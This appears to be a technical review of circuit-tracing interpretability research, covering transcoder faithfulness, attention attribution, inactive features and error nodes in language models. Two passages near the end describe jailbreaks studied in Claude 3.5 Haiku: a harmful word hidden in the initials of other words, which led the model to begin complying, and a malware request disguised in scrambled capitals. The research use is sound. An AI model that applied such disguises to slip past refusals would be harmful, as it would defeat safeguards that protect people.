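*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, repeats the check with a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Goodfire trained the CLT on 100 million tokens, and it has about 590,000 features across GPT2-small's 12 layers.

Its researchers traced one prompt, "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". For each of the ten most likely endings, they took the 16 features with the strongest direct edges to it. They then ran about 100 prompts with different start years to see when each feature was active and which endings it promoted. These are some of the features they chose to describe:

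| Feature | Start years that activate it | Endings it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| 425104 | nearly all | above 12, and especially above 60 |
| 461858 | 06 to 14 | about 10 to 30 |
| 349410 | 11 only | around 11 |
| 402486 | below 27 | small numbers |
| 399423 | odd years | even numbers |
| 475549 | mostly years ending in 1 | numbers ending in 2 |

The graph correctly traced information from the start year to the end of the prompt. The first two features clearly help to produce a later year, but some of the others don't. Feature 402486 promotes small numbers, yet it ranked 14th of 137 features by influence. Feature 399423 ranked sixth for the ending "20", although whether a year is odd or even has nothing to do with whether it is later. In ordinary text, this feature activates just before the second half of a contrast, such as "pros and cons". Goodfire suggests that it represents opposites in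 general, but testing this would require an intervention.

These results are messier than those from the patching experiments. Some features barely respond to the start year, and others look like entries in a lookup table. This is partly because Goodfire chose its features using one prompt. A feature for start years in the sixties would be inactive on "1711", so it could not have been chosen. Dunefsky and colleagues avoided this problem by ranking features over 100 prompts.

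Goodfire also relied on logit attribution alone and didn't ablate the features to see how much of the behaviour they produce together, so the replication can't show whether the odd ones matter to the original model. The activating text and the logit effects sometimes disagreed. For example, the text for feature 425104 suggests it picks out the later of several dates, but its effect on the output hardly changes with the start year. From this graph alone, a researcher who didn't know the answer might have described a loose set of number heuristics and missed the comparison with the start year.

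In a review by researchers from five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues suggest that the narrow features probably arise because transcoder training rewards sparsity. They point to a similar problem with addition. Other research found that models arrange numbers along a helix and add them with trigonometric operations, but transcoder graphs show many separate features for particular combinations of digits. The transcoder may reproduce the model's answers while splitting the structure that produces them into separate features.

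Narrow features aren't always an artefact, though. Ameisen and colleagues show that some kind of intermediate step is unavoidable in addition. Suppose a feature's pre-activation $h$ depends on a weighted sum of information about two numbers. Then for any numbers $x$, $y$, $z$ and $w$:

$$h(x, y) + h(z, w) = h(x, w) + h(z, y)$$

If both terms on the left are positive, at least one on the right must be positive too. A feature for "the sum is 5" that activated on 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 would therefore also have to activate on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The same is true of a single neuron. The model therefore needs an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs of digits may represent. But the argument doesn't show that the model's intermediate step is divided up in the same way as those features.

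### When the outputs match but the mechanism doesn't

These disagreements are about mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which a transcoder's mechanism matches the original model's. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) compares the problem to sorting algorithms. Two programs can sort every list correctly using completely different steps, so checking their outputs can't show which one is running.

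He argues that the problem is more serious for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because a transcoder describes how the model computes something, while an SAE describes what its activations contain. An awkward description of activations can still be true. But a transcoder can have readable features, reproduce the MLP's output accurately, and still be wrong about how the MLP computes it. The error may become visible only on unusual inputs, where the transcoder and the MLP give different outputs.

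Transcoders have some protection against this because they have to match the model after every MLP, not just at the end. Two sorting programs that had to agree on the contents of memory after every step would probably be the same program. The protection is weaker for a CLT because its early features can skip the steps in between.

In the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia :: Copenhagen:", the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) may collapse the mutual reinforcement between Copenhagen and Denmark features into first-layer features.

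The collapse leaves out little of interest if the later Copenhagen features only repeat and strengthen the first ones. That could be all they do, because in many models the norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and a piece of information has to grow with it to avoid being drowned out. But if the Denmark features help keep the Copenhagen features active, the CLT's graph omits something the later layers do.

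Suppressing the Denmark features in a middle layer of the original model would help decide between these possibilities. The layers between those features and the later Copenhagen features would have to run freely, without constrained patching. If the Copenhagen features then weakened, the reinforcement would be real. If they didn't, the shorter account would be more plausible.

### Planting a circuit

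In a language model, nobody knows for certain which account is right. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* gets around this with a small network whose weights the researchers set by hand. It takes four inputs, each 1 or -1, and computes whether exactly one of $a$ and $b$ is 1 and exactly one of $c$ and $d$ is 1. The first layer has four neurons:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1)$$

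$$g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

The second layer combines them:

$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

For example, if $a$ and $c$ are 1 and $b$ and $d$ are -1, then $e$ and $g$ are 1, and so is $i$. If $d$ changes to 1, $g$ becomes 0 and so does $i$.

With enough pressure towards sparsity, the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reproduced every output perfectly without activating any second-layer features. It used eight first-layer features as a lookup table. Four detected the combinations of inputs that make the answer true, and the other four detected that one of the two conditions had failed. A per-layer transcoder learned the real second step.

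An intervention exposes the difference. If a researcher sets $e$ to 0 between the layers in the first example, the network's answer changes from 1 to 0, but the CLT predicts no change because its features compute the answer from $a$, $b$, $c$ and $d$ alone.

The sparsity penalty encourages such shortcuts because it depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers, the combined length is $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Four separate features that each write one such vector would have a total length of 4. If we ignore the fact that the penalty levels off, the shortcut is penalized half as much. Possible fixes include penalizing each decoder vector separately and letting features write only to the next few layers. The second would also reduce the compute needed for training, but a concept that really does persist through the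 model would again need several features.

The toy model has only 16 possible inputs, so a CLT can easily memorise them all. A lookup table for ordinary language would be far too large, which may force a CLT to learn more of the real steps. But the researchers found signs of the same problem in Gemma-2-2B when it recites the MIT software licence, where "sell" follows "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". Per-layer transcoders showed general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Steering these features made the model write "selling" instead, and had a similar effect on an invented licence. The CLT's graph had no matching features and suggested that the model had memorised the passage.

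The steering results make the per-layer account more convincing, at least for the verb features. But the evidence comes from one passage and one pair of transcoders, and each set of features could be missing something the other contains.

Models trained with most of their weights at zero fall between hand-built networks and ordinary language models. Researchers can prune such a model to only the parts needed for a simple behaviour, leaving a circuit small enough to read in full. Training transcoders on the unpruned model and comparing their graphs with this circuit would be a much harder test than recovering a Boolean function. Even a good match would be limited evidence about ordinary models, because sparse weights remove much of the superposition that transcoders are meant to handle.

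### Memorising what the model never memorised

Olah demonstrates another kind of unfaithfulness, which doesn't need a CLT. His original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list, using two neurons per number:

$$y_i = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

A transcoder trained on random sparse inputs finds this solution easily. Olah then made one input, $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \ldots)$, appear repeatedly, in about 5% of the data in one example. The transcoder learned an extra feature that activates on $p$ and writes $p$ to the output:

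$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(\lambda\, p \cdot x - b)$$

The original model treats $p$ like any other input, so a feature that memorises $p$ describes a mechanism the model doesn't have. Training favours this feature because it handles $p$ with one active feature instead of the three that the faithful solution needs. Olah found that such features require both repetition and pressure towards sparsity, and that the product of the two determines whether they form.

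For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and $b$ is 2 (both invented values), and only the memorising feature is active near $p$. On $p$, its activation is 3 - 2 = 1, so the first three outputs are all 1, as they should be. If the first input falls from 1 to 0.8, the right outputs are 0.8, 1 and 1. But the feature's activation falls to 0.8, so the transcoder gives 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8, wrongly predicting that changing one input affects all three outputs.

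Boilerplate text that appears many times in training data could have the same effect on a language model's transcoder. But the model may well have memorised the text too, in which case a feature for it would be correct. A researcher who finds such a feature can test this by making small changes to the text and comparing how the MLP and the transcoder respond.

### Training for a faithful mechanism

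Olah proposes building this comparison into training through Jacobian matching, which adds a penalty for the squared difference between the Jacobians of the MLP and the transcoder. For the first three numbers near $p$, the original model's Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, while the memorising feature's Jacobian has ones everywhere. The penalty here is 6 because the six off-diagonal entries are each wrong by 1.

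Calculating the full matrices for a large model would be too expensive. Olah instead compares their effects on random directions. For a random vector $v$ of length 1 in $K$ dimensions:

$$\left\| J_{\text{MLP}} - J_{\text{TC}} \right\|_F^2 = K\, \mathbb{E}_v \left\| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \right\|_2^2$$

The left side is the sum of the squared differences between the entries, and $\mathbb{E}_v$ is the average over random directions. In the toy model, the penalty removed the memorising feature, but the features that replaced it were slightly distorted.

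Olah calls these results very preliminary and points out two problems. A transcoder might satisfy the penalty with features that have large weights but rarely activate strongly, which would improve its Jacobian without making it more faithful. Matching the MLP's Jacobian perfectly may also be undesirable. If a concept is spread over ten neurons that also represent other things, the MLP's Jacobian includes small responses related to those things, and copying them would add clutter.

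The second problem makes existing measurements harder to judge. Shabalin and Piotrowski scored a Gemma 3 transcoder's local behaviour at about 0.3, where 1 is perfect. That suggests plenty of room for improvement, but nobody knows how high a good transcoder should score.

### Replacing features with transforms

A more radical remedy is to change what the replacement is made of. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, describe an alternative to transcoders called a MOLT:

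$$f(x) = \sum_t \phi\left(e_t \cdot x - b_t\right) U_t V_t\, x$$

The first factor determines how active transform $t$ is, much as an encoder vector does for a transcoder feature. A feature writes a fixed direction, but a transform multiplies the incoming vector by the matrix $U_t V_t$, so the direction it writes depends on its input. In principle, one transform could turn "France" into "Paris" and "Denmark" into "Copenhagen", while a transcoder might need a feature for each country.

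On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest MOLTs balanced accuracy and sparsity better than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computing power. On the 18-layer model, the MOLTs' Jacobians were also substantially closer to the original MLP's. The transcoders' Jacobians got worse as the transcoders grew, while the MOLTs' Jacobians were more stable.

Part of the MOLT's advantage in matching the Jacobian is built in, because the linear map of a transcoder with 50 active features has rank at most 50, while a single transform can have rank up to 512. At the same L0, the MOLT can therefore use much more complicated units, even when both have the same total number of parameters. The better Jacobian match is still real, but a MOLT may not be as easy to read as a transcoder with the same L0.

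Early results on readability are mixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that when a transform activates is about as interpretable as when a transcoder feature does, but that what the transform does to its input is harder to interpret. Some transforms performed recognisable operations in attribution graphs. Many others activated on common words such as "is", or added little, as with a "France" transform on the connection from "France" to "Paris". Transforms don't represent concepts themselves, so a researcher also needs SAEs before and after the layer, and their errors become part of the circuit.

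## What the traced circuit leaves out

An attribution graph can omit the step a researcher wants to understand, even if every connection it shows is correct. Tracing holds attention patterns fixed, so the graph doesn't explain why a head attended to one word and not another. The graph also contains only active features, so it leaves out features that sometimes matter because something kept them inactive. Any path that reaches an error node stops there.

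A researcher studying an unknown mechanism may mistake what the graph shows for the whole circuit, whereas she would probably notice a missing step in a familiar one.

### What the heads moved, but not why

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". In the attribution graph, features for "Sally" at the first mention of the name connect directly to features that promote "Sally" at the end. The graph therefore shows only that the model wrote "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It doesn't show why the model repeated that word rather than "visiting" or "sad", which also occurred earlier.

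Elhage and colleagues had already explained this kind of repetition in much smaller models. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current word, here "Aunt", and attends to what came after it. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their graph might be a step backwards in this case.

Induction is familiar enough that a researcher could guess the missing step. Guessing is harder when Haiku is asked which year World War II ended, with the options (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The model answers "B", and the graph traces this to a feature that activates on tokens following "(B)". The graph doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year. It also gave no sign of three features that the team found by searching separately. These seem to activate on correct answers to multiple-choice questions, and interventions showed that they matter.

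Ameisen and colleagues mostly chose case studies in which attention wasn't the interesting part of the computation. They found that on many other prompts, their graphs are "essentially useless" because they don't show how attention patterns are computed. Much of the work from 2026 has the same gap. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* freezes attention patterns, and *ADAG* blocks gradients through the query and key paths, even though it traces neurons instead of transcoder features.

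### Attributing attention to pairs of features

To explain why a head attended to a position, a researcher has to break down the attention score. Before normalisation across positions, the score depends on the residual stream at the position doing the attending, $x_q$ (the query side), and at the position it might attend to, $x_k$ (the key side):

$$s = x_q^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, x_k$$

Each of these vectors is approximately a sum of features, so she can multiply out the product. If $a_i$ and $v_i$ are the activation and direction of a feature on the query side, and $a_j$ and $v_j$ are those of a feature on the key side, then:

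$$s = \sum_i \sum_j a_i\, a_j \left(v_i^{\top}\, W_{QK}\, v_j\right) + \text{terms involving biases or errors}$$

Liu and Deng derive the same expression for SAE features, with a constant that rescales the score. The bracketed part is fixed, like a virtual weight, but it belongs to a pair of features. Suppose the bracketed part is 0.4 for a query feature with activation 2.0 and a key feature with activation 1.5. Together they add 2.0 × 1.5 × 0.4 = 1.2 to the score. If either is inactive, they add nothing, so there is no meaningful way to split the 1.2 between them.

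The number of terms in an attention score grows quadratically with the number of active features, because each term pairs a feature at the query position with one at the key position. With 100 active features at each position, a list of contributors to one target has 100 entries per source position, but one attention score has 10,000 pairs. Doubling the number of active features raises this to 40,000 pairs. A twenty-token prompt in GPT2-small has 210 pairs of positions and 144 heads, so explaining every score would take about 300 million terms with 100 active features per position.

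*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) keeps the analysis manageable by examining only the heads that carry important edges and listing the largest pairs for each. Finding those heads is difficult in a transcoder graph because an edge can run through chains of heads in several layers. If two features are five layers apart and each layer has 12 heads, a path can go through any head or skip the layer, which gives $13^5$, or about 370,000, combinations before counting the tokens in between.

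Kamath and colleagues therefore replaced the transcoders with SAEs on the residual stream at every layer. Each edge then spans one layer, and the part that head $h$ carries from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$, called its head loading, is:

$$a_s\, a_t \left(v_t^{\top}\, O_h V_h\, v_s\right) \times \text{attention}_h(p_s, p_t)$$

$O_h V_h$ is the head's OV matrix, and $p_s$ and $p_t$ are the two positions. Giving up transcoders is a serious drawback, because a connection through an MLP may then hold only for the prompt at hand, which is the problem transcoders were meant to solve. The team also tried two designs that replace or break down the attention layers' outputs, one of which keeps the transcoders. In both, errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

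### What the feature pairs revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the method found two steps. Some heads move information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally", because query features for first names interact with key features for titles such as "Aunt" and "Mr.". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to the names of aunts and uncles in particular. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for an aunt's or uncle's name on "Sally", but only when calculating those heads' attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt.

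This effect required intervening on roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads. Freezing the attention patterns of all the other heads cut the number needed by more than half, which suggests that other heads normally compensate for the intervention.

For the World War II question, the important heads attend to positions with "correct answer" features, more strongly when the model is about to answer a multiple-choice question. Steering these features down on 1945 and up on another option changed the model's choice. This work filled the gap in the original graph but did not fully explain how the model knows that 1945 is correct. The "correct answer" features seem to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, and error nodes hide the rest.

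A question about bananas provides better evidence that the method can find unexpected mechanisms. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. One group of heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two fit together, and another group does so when they don't. Kamath and colleagues had expected the model to work out that bananas are yellow and compare this with the colour in the question, but they found no clear evidence of that.

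An ordinary attribution graph would have hidden this because it adds all the heads together. The features sending information from "banana" were fairly generic in both cases, and their differences didn't explain the two answers. The relevant difference was which heads carried the information. To test this explanation, the team replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads, which changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seem to distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23".

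### Attention as a competition

Even a full list of feature pairs explains a score, not the attention pattern. A function called softmax converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

$$\text{attention}_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

A head can therefore attend to a position because the scores elsewhere are low. Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, describe a head that does this with cities and countries. They wrote 185 sentences that each listed five cities as belonging to one country, though one was foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country to the foreign city more than to any other city. The country's query vector points away from the key vectors of its own cities, with an average cosine similarity of -0.47, and is nearly perpendicular to those of foreign cities, at 0.01.

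Suppose the four matching cities each have a score of -2 and the foreign city has a score of 0. Ignoring all other words, the foreign city gets $1 / (1 + 4e^{-2})$, or about 65%, of the attention. A researcher who lists the feature pairs behind its score may find nothing of interest, because the explanation is in the other four cities' negative scores. Kamath and colleagues' method calculates those scores but can't yet pick out important suppression automatically, so the researcher has to know to look at them. Many models also add information about word positions directly to the queries and keys, so residual stream features can't fully account for a score.

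The feature pairs can also suggest a rule that is too simple. Haiku's tokenizer splits years from 1000 to 1999 into two tokens, such as "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues found a head that attends from the last three digits back to the "1". Its feature pairs fit this description. But when the researchers tried every year in the same sentence, the head attended strongly only up to 1986, a cutoff that neither the pairs nor the attention patterns had shown.

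### Replacing or simplifying attention layers

A more natural approach would be to train a sparse, readable replacement for attention, as transcoders are for MLPs. One reason to try this is that a head may be the wrong unit. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained multi-token transcoders, whose features can move between positions using any combination of a layer's heads. When they restricted each feature to a single head, the transcoders typically needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. This is reasonable evidence that models spread some attention behaviours across several heads.

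Multi-token transcoders reuse the original model's attention patterns, so they can't explain those patterns. SAEs trained on an attention layer's output have the same limitation. Jermyn and colleagues also tried to learn features that reproduce the patterns, each made of one query direction and one key direction. They struggled to reduce the normalised error to about 0.25 without using too many active features. However many features they allowed, around a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They suspected that a reasonable number of such simple pairs may not be able to describe how attention patterns form.

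Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa) learns its own query and key calculations. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025) uses Lorsa and transcoders to replace the attention and MLPs of a two-layer model, and recovers an induction circuit that includes the feature pairs behind the attention scores. The model was too small to show much else. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026), in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*, announced that the Neuronpedia website can trace prompts in a larger model, Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B, using Lorsa and transcoders from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University. For each attention node, the site lists the query and key features that contributed most, both individually and in pairs.

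This is probably the best starting point for someone who suspects that attention is central to an unknown circuit, at least if a small model will do. But Luger and colleagues point out that Lorsa's query-key calculations are still complicated and hard to interpret, and that all these replacements split a general behaviour such as copying into many separate features. Replacing the attention layers also introduces its own reconstruction errors.

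Another approach keeps the same units and looks for simpler structure in the query-key calculation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) splits the space that queries and keys share into a few low-dimensional parts that people can interpret. A head's score is high when its query and key line up within one of these parts. This could avoid much of the growth in pairs, because researchers would examine a few parts instead of thousands of combinations.

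It is also possible to change the model. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained existing models further so that they use as few attention connections as possible while predicting text nearly as well:

| Model | Loss before | Target loss | Attention connections still active |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 3.48 | 3.50 | 0.22% |
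| OLMo-7B | 2.25 | 2.29 | 0.44% |

The circuits found after the extra training used as few as a quarter of the heads and a hundredth of the connections. In graphs made with CLTs, fewer heads carried each edge, which made it easier to see where an influence came from. But these circuits belong to the new model, which the extra training pushed towards simpler ways of computing its answers. Someone investigating a particular deployed model can use this method to form hypotheses, and then has to test them on the original.

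### Features that matter because they are inactive

An inactive feature contributes nothing to later ones, so it doesn't appear in the graph. Leaving out inactive features makes graphs small enough to read, but relies on the assumption that only active features help produce the output.

Haiku's handling of unfamiliar names shows how this can fail. The model answers "Basketball" when asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, but apologises and says it doesn't know when asked the same about Michael Batkin, an invented name. Ameisen and colleagues report that features for familiar people and answerable questions suppress the model's "can't answer" features. Companion work suggests that the "can't answer" features are active by default whenever a user asks a question. A familiar name lets the model answer partly by switching them off.

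Suppose, with invented numbers, that a "can't answer" feature gets 3.0 from features that detect a user's question and -4.0 from features for a known answer. Its total input is -1.0, so its activation is zero. The graph for "Basketball" then omits both the feature and the connection that suppressed it. The researcher sees a path from "Jordan" to basketball, but no sign that the model would have declined to answer without that suppression. Pruning by absolute influence keeps suppression between active features, but it can't recover this connection because the inactive feature was never in the graph.

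The team found these features by comparing pairs of prompts about known and unknown people, looking at features active in at least one prompt of each pair. The "can't answer" features are active on the Batkin prompt, so tracing can show what drives them. Researchers can then add them to the Jordan graph by hand to see what suppresses them there. Interventions mostly supported the explanation. Activating the "known answer" features on the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. But activating the features for unknown names on the Jordan prompt wasn't enough to make the model decline, so the explanation is incomplete.

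This works only because the researcher chose the right comparison. Replacing Jordan with an invented person makes sense if she already suspects that familiarity matters. If she had compared the question about Jordan's sport with one about his birthplace, the "can't answer" features would probably have been inactive on both, and she would have learned nothing about them. A comparison can reveal an inactive feature only if that feature is active on the other prompt, and there are endless other prompts to choose from.

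Companion work describes a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, that hid a dangerous word in the initials of other words. Haiku spelled out the word and began to comply before refusing. The graph couldn't show why the refusal features hadn't activated sooner. The same request in plain words produced an immediate refusal, so it was an obvious comparison. Comparing the two prompts helped identify a feature that was active on the plain request but inactive at the crucial point in the disguised one. Activating it there could make the model refuse at once, but only if the attention patterns were free to change. The explanation therefore involved both a missing feature and a change in attention, and an ordinary graph would show neither.

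Ameisen and colleagues suggest looking for inactive features that would turn on if the researcher ablated a single active one, which requires no second prompt. This search would find the "can't answer" feature in the invented example, since removing the -4.0 raises its input to 3.0. But if a second feature also contributed -4.0, the total would be -5.0, and removing either suppressor would leave it at -1.0, so the search would miss the "can't answer" feature. The search could also return many irrelevant features that were just below their thresholds. The researcher would still need to check which of them affect the output when she activates them in the original model.

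Studying the fixed weights between features can also miss cases where one feature suppresses another. Many strong weights are interference, and an obvious way to filter them out is to keep only the connections between features that are sometimes active together. But if one feature consistently prevents another from activating, the two are never active together, so this filter would remove the connection between them.

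### Where the trace ends in errors

Error nodes are a limitation even for good transcoders on ordinary text. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers. A CLT with the same number of active features in every layer left an average of 27.6% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. The unexplained share was about 5 to 12% in the first few layers and over 40% in layers 15 to 19. A trace is therefore most likely to run into a large error in the middle of the model, where features tend to be most abstract.

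Their method divides the same total number of active features among the layers, so that harder layers get more. This lowered the average to 27.1% and improved layers 15 to 19 by 1.3 to 1.6 percentage points. The improvement is small, and it came partly from doing worse on the last nine layers.

A graph can look much more complete than these figures suggest. The CLTs that Draye and colleagues trained with CLT-Forge leave 20 to 30% of the variance unexplained, yet reach a replacement score of 0.8 and a completeness score of 0.95. Some of the missing variance may not matter to the output. But the scores measure errors only through their effect on the graph's features and outputs. If the transcoder has no feature for a concept at any layer, the graph has no node for that concept, so missing inputs to that node can't lower the score.

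The clearest failure involves a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals. Haiku refuses it, and features related to refusal are active just before its reply. Ameisen and colleagues couldn't trace these features back to how the model recognised the request as harmful, because nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The graph is compatible with the model having reconstructed the hidden words, reacted to a few readable ones, or treated the disguise itself as suspicious.

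### Why unusual inputs come out worst

Training makes this kind of failure likely, because it minimises the average error over a large amount of text, and a transcoder has a limited number of features. Suppose one possible feature would reduce the squared error by 10 on one token in a million, and another would reduce it by 0.1 on one token in a thousand. Their effects on the average are:

$$10 \times 10^{-6} = 0.00001 \qquad\qquad 0.1 \times 10^{-3} = 0.0001$$

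Training favours the second feature by a factor of ten, although the first is a hundred times more useful where it applies. There is even less reason to expect the transcoder's output to match the MLP's on text unlike anything in the training data, since training never compared the two on such inputs.

Other design choices can make reconstruction worse on rare inputs. Zhuo and colleagues also tested a CLT that chooses its active features across a whole batch of text during training, then uses a fixed threshold for each feature afterwards. The team estimated each threshold from the batches in which that feature was most active, so the thresholds were too high, especially for rare features. The average number of active features fell from 360 to 289, and the unexplained variance rose from 27.0% to 29.0%. The variance figure is an average over all tokens, so the loss could be much larger on the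 few that depend on rare features.

Researchers normally measure error on text from the same sources as the training data, which doesn't show how bad the problem is on inputs that are rare there. Someone investigating a model often cares most about those rare inputs, such as jailbreaks or inputs that cause strange failures or trigger hidden behaviour. In their review of the field, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues report that error nodes are often so common that they prevent researchers from tracing the important circuits.

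A researcher interested in a class of unusual inputs can add examples of it to the transcoder's training data and check the error on new ones. This is less useful for behaviours she doesn't know about, and it risks creating features that memorise the examples. For a single prompt, tracing neurons at the affected layers and tokens is probably the best remedy, because neurons leave no reconstruction error. She can study even an ambiguous neuron on other text, whereas an error node is a different vector on every prompt.

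She can also find where the missing computation matters by subtracting the error from the original model at one layer and token at a time, letting later layers run freely. If subtracting it at one point sharply weakens the refusal features, the neurons there are the ones to examine. She can test some explanations without a graph. If the model also refuses a harmless request scrambled in the same way, the disguise alone can trigger a refusal. If it answers the harmless request correctly, it can decode at least some scrambled text, which makes it more plausible that it decoded the harmful request too.

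## Extending a circuit from one prompt to many

An attribution graph explains one output on one prompt, but researchers usually want to know how a model handles a class of inputs. For example, the graph for "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" shows how an 18-layer model produced "DAG", but not whether the model completes other acronyms the same way or what it would do with a six-word name.

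Most progress in extending circuits from one prompt to many has come from studying narrow domains or comparing many prompts. The virtual weights between features seem like the obvious tool because they are the same on every prompt, but they are hard to interpret in practice.

### Why a large weight can mean nothing

The main obstacle is interference between features. They all read from and write to the same residual stream, which has far fewer dimensions than a transcoder has features, so their vectors can't all be perpendicular. Nearly every pair of features therefore has a nonzero virtual weight, even if the two never activate together and so never affect each other.

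In 1,000 dimensions, the dot product of two random vectors of length 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.03. Suppose a feature has one real connection with a weight of 0.1, and 10 million other features point in random directions. Nearly 8,000 of them will have a larger positive weight by chance, and the largest will be around 0.17.

Ameisen and colleagues found signs of this in their 18-layer model. They took 1,000 features that are active in addition problems, calculated all their virtual weights, and checked about 150 million tokens to see which pairs activated together. Even among positive weights above the 99.9999th percentile, a significant proportion connected features that never activated together in the sample. Some of those pairs might do so on other text, so the team treats the result as suggestive.

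*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* gives more direct evidence, from a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. The largest direct weight from the token "IN" to the output promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This weight can only make predictions worse, but it does little harm because other contributions usually outweigh it.

The same study shows that a weight's size is an unreliable guide to whether it matters. For a feature that activates on Chinese text, the largest weights promote pieces of Chinese characters, as expected. But for a feature that activates on French word endings, the largest weights promote Arabic script. A third feature activates on line breaks, but its largest positive weights come from token positions. Those weights don't matter, because an attention path contributes nearly the opposite amount, which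 keeps the total roughly constant.

In toy models, Olah and colleagues could tell real weights from interference weights by training the same model twice from different random seeds, because only the real weights came out similar both times. Researchers rarely have a second training run of a large model to compare, so they need another way to filter out interference weights.

### Weighting connections by activation

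One option is to combine each virtual weight with data on how often the two features activate together. Ameisen and colleagues use a measure called target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA). For a source feature $i$ and a later target feature $j$, with activations $a_i$ and $a_j$ and virtual weight $V_{ij}$, it is:

$$V_{ij}^{\text{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[a_j\, a_i\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[a_j\right]}\; V_{ij}$$

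$\mathbb{E}$ is an average over all tokens in a dataset. The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token weighted by the target's activation. Tokens where the target is barely active get little weight, which is useful because weak activations are often hard to interpret.

As an invented example, suppose a target feature is active on four tokens in a dataset, with activations of 4, 3, 2 and 1. Four earlier features have connections to it:

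| Source feature | Virtual weight | Activations on the four tokens | Weighted average | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 3, 3, 1, 0 | 2.3 | 1.15 |
| Q | 3.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0.05 | 20, 20, 20, 20 | 20 | 1.0 |
| S | -4.0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |

P's weighted average is (4 × 3 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 10 = 2.3. Q has the largest positive weight but is never active with the target, so TWERA removes it as interference, as it is meant to. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections of a "say a game name" feature by TWERA instead of raw weight, many unrelated features disappeared from the top of the list, but a feature for ultimate frisbee stayed.

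As a side effect, R ranks almost as high as P despite its tiny weight, because it is strongly active everywhere. The team often saw this in real features, so TWERA reorders the connections as well as filtering them. Golimblevskaia and colleagues object that this makes the result depend on the dataset. Adding text on which Q and the target are both active could move Q from last place to first.

S is the most serious problem because TWERA, like any filter based on features being active together, hides suppression. S may score zero only because it keeps the target inactive wherever S is active, but TWERA does not distinguish it from Q.

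To tell the two apart, a researcher can leave out S's contribution on the tokens where S is active and check how often the target would then activate. If it often would, S really does suppress the target.

Even a good filter leaves many connections to interpret. The study of the tiny language model measured each weight's effect on the output and found that TWERA gives results quite similar to this more exact measure. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect raised the model's loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of loss), and removing 85% raised it by 0.1. But the model has about 331 million connections when written out as virtual weights, so the remaining 15% is about 50 million, or 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. Some of those are harmful too, though the weights with the largest effects are overwhelmingly helpful.

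Reading all the global weights of a large model is therefore unrealistic for now. The weights are more useful for answering specific questions about a few features. For example, Anthropic's companion work to the circuit-tracing paper found that general features for harmful requests get input from features for many specific kinds of harm.

### Addition on every pair of numbers

Interference is much less of a problem if a researcher considers only features active in one narrow domain. Ameisen and colleagues did this for addition, using all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept only features active on at least 10 prompts. In the 18-layer model, 2,931 features are prominent on these problems, and they form about 4.3 million pairs, compared with about 50 trillion for a transcoder with 10 million features.

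For each feature, the team plotted its activation on a grid with one number on each axis. Within this domain, the plot is a complete description of what the feature responds to. A feature for the value of the sum appears as a diagonal line, and a feature for the last digits of both numbers appears as a regular grid of points. Most of the features are of three types:

| Type | What it responds to | Examples |
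|---|---|---|
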